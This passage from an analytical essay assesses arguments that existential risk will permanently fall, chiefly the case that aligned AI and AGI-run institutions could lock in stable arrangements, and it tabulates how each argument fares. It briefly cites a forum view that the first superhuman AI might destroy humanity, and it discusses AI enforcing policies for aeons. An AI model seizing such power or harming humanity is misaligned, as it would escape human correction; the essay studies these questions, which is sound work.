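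One participant in the discussion of Thorstad's argument thought that large reductions are routine in engineering, and mentioned aircraft and computers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 flights in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This is impressive, but it is a 39-fold fall over about half a century, and engineers had many crashes to learn from.

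The items on the list differ in how long they are likely to last. Once sterilizing lamps are built into every ceiling, keeping them may take little effort, and local production may last because it is cheap. Detectors are more like malaria control, because a detector that never finds anything is an obvious thing to cut from a budget. Each item also addresses a known danger. Barriers against disease do nothing about an unknown physical process, and the general resilience from local production may not be enough. To cover unknown dangers, Shulman relies more on the two items that involve AI.

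### Stable institutions and aligned AI

One of those items is that aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend) would block threats from misaligned AI, among much else. The other is that technology will make policies extremely stable. Shulman imagines AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. He adds that the world will probably keep changing arrangements until it reaches one that lasts.

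This last idea is an argument about permanence. Only stable arrangements last, so nobody has to explain why this century is special. Suppose each century has a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance that the world enters a safe arrangement it never leaves, and a 70% chance of neither. The world must eventually reach either catastrophe or the safe arrangement, and the chance that it ends up safe is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one in three.

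Past states give little reason to believe that such an arrangement exists, since none of the samples described earlier showed states becoming safer with age. If the arrangement had even a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down each century, its chance of lasting a million years would again be about one in 22,000. So anyone making this argument has to explain what is different about future institutions.

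Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman do so in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They ask what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do at least as well as people at nearly all work that matters. Human institutions drift because their members die, their successors want something else, and later generations read the founding documents differently. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove each of these causes:

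1. People can store a detailed description of an institution's goals as digital data, with many copies and regular checks for errors.
2. AI systems can interpret and pursue those goals without ageing, and the institution can restore an earlier version of any system that changes.
3. If the institution has enough economic and military power, it can prevent rebellion and survive natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

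Copying matters because it can protect a document from change in a way that no monastery or parliament can protect its purposes. Suppose that each of 21 copies has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and that somebody compares them every year and restores the majority version. The chance that most copies are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in 10^17. Over a million years, the chance of this happening is about 3 in 100 billion.

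The figure again assumes that errors in the copies are independent. Copies protect against random errors, but not against a mistake in the original document. If the institution's designers misunderstood a danger or gave the AI systems a subtly wrong goal, the copies would preserve that mistake, and the stability of the arrangement would make it hard to correct.

*AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about what would be technically feasible. It does not show that people will build such an institution, or that its goals will include keeping existential risk low. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds other ways for today's choices to have lasting effects, including rulers who don't die of old age and people who deliberately fix their own or their successors' preferences. These would make many outcomes more durable, including bad ones. A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe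 under the usual definitions, so the stable arrangements that AI might make possible support the time of perils hypothesis only if they preserve humanity's potential.

Participants in the discussion of Thorstad's post disagreed about how likely those are. One thought that the danger from AI is by its nature a time of perils, because the first superhuman AI either destroys humanity or does not, and if it does not, any later, more hostile AI will face a powerful opponent with a head start. Another doubted that an AI that had spared humanity would keep good values for several million years, or cooperate with AI systems in distant settlements that had different values. A third thought that people could probably build an extremely robust institution without AI, by organizing themselves in new ways that catch errors, but that nobody is close to knowing how to do this.

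Thorstad left this argument out of *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many questions for a single paper. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes a premise that often accompanies it, that AI will improve itself so quickly that it soon becomes vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that this is unlikely because ideas get harder to find, some steps can't go faster and physical limits remain. If he is right, a permanent institution might take longer to arrive. But the lock-in argument doesn't require a sudden leap, because AI systems that reached the necessary ability slowly could still copy themselves, check for errors and enforce a treaty. His objection therefore mainly affects when the fall would happen, and so humanity's chance of surviving until then.

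This argument covers more dangers than the other four. A world institution could watch for dangerous new technologies and forbid them before anyone used them, which is roughly what Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. But if people discovered one potentially fatal technology per century, the institution would have to contain all but one in 50,000 of them to reach a floor of one in 50,000. No human police force comes close to being that reliable, and we don't know whether an AI system could be.

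### The results side by side

The table shows how each argument does on the four tests.

| Argument | Cause | Depth | Permanence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and safety spending | Passes, if rivalry does not absorb the wealth | Open: the fall takes about 2,300 years on the model's own settings | Passes, if technology keeps growing fast | Open: one equation stands for all future technology |
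| Space settlement | Passes for local dangers | Open: a common cause sets the floor | Passes, if survivors always resettle | Open for dangers that can travel |
| Finite stock of technologies | Passes for new dangers only | Open: old dangers remain | Passes, if old dangers stay under control | Passes, once the stock is exhausted |
| Protective technologies | Passes | Passes for some known dangers, if the defences fail independently | Open where defences need upkeep | Open |
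| Stable institutions or aligned AI | Passes, if people build them with safety among their goals | Open: almost no failures are allowable | Passes, if the founding design is sound | Passes, if the institution can recognise new dangers in time |

Since different arguments leave different tests unresolved, a defender might combine them. For example, growth could pay for defences and settlements while a world institution dealt with new inventions. Some combinations don't work, such as the growth model with the argument from a finite stock. The finite-stock argument needs technological progress to end, but the growth model needs it to continue for thousands of years. If progress stops in that model, the hazard stays constant, which makes catastrophe certain.

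The chance of a permanent fall also depends on whether any one of the five arguments would be enough or all five are needed. If each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of a permanent fall would be about 5% if one success were enough, and one in ten billion if all five were needed. The table suggests something in between, because no argument passes every test alone, but a sound and lasting institution could make most of the other arguments unnecessary.
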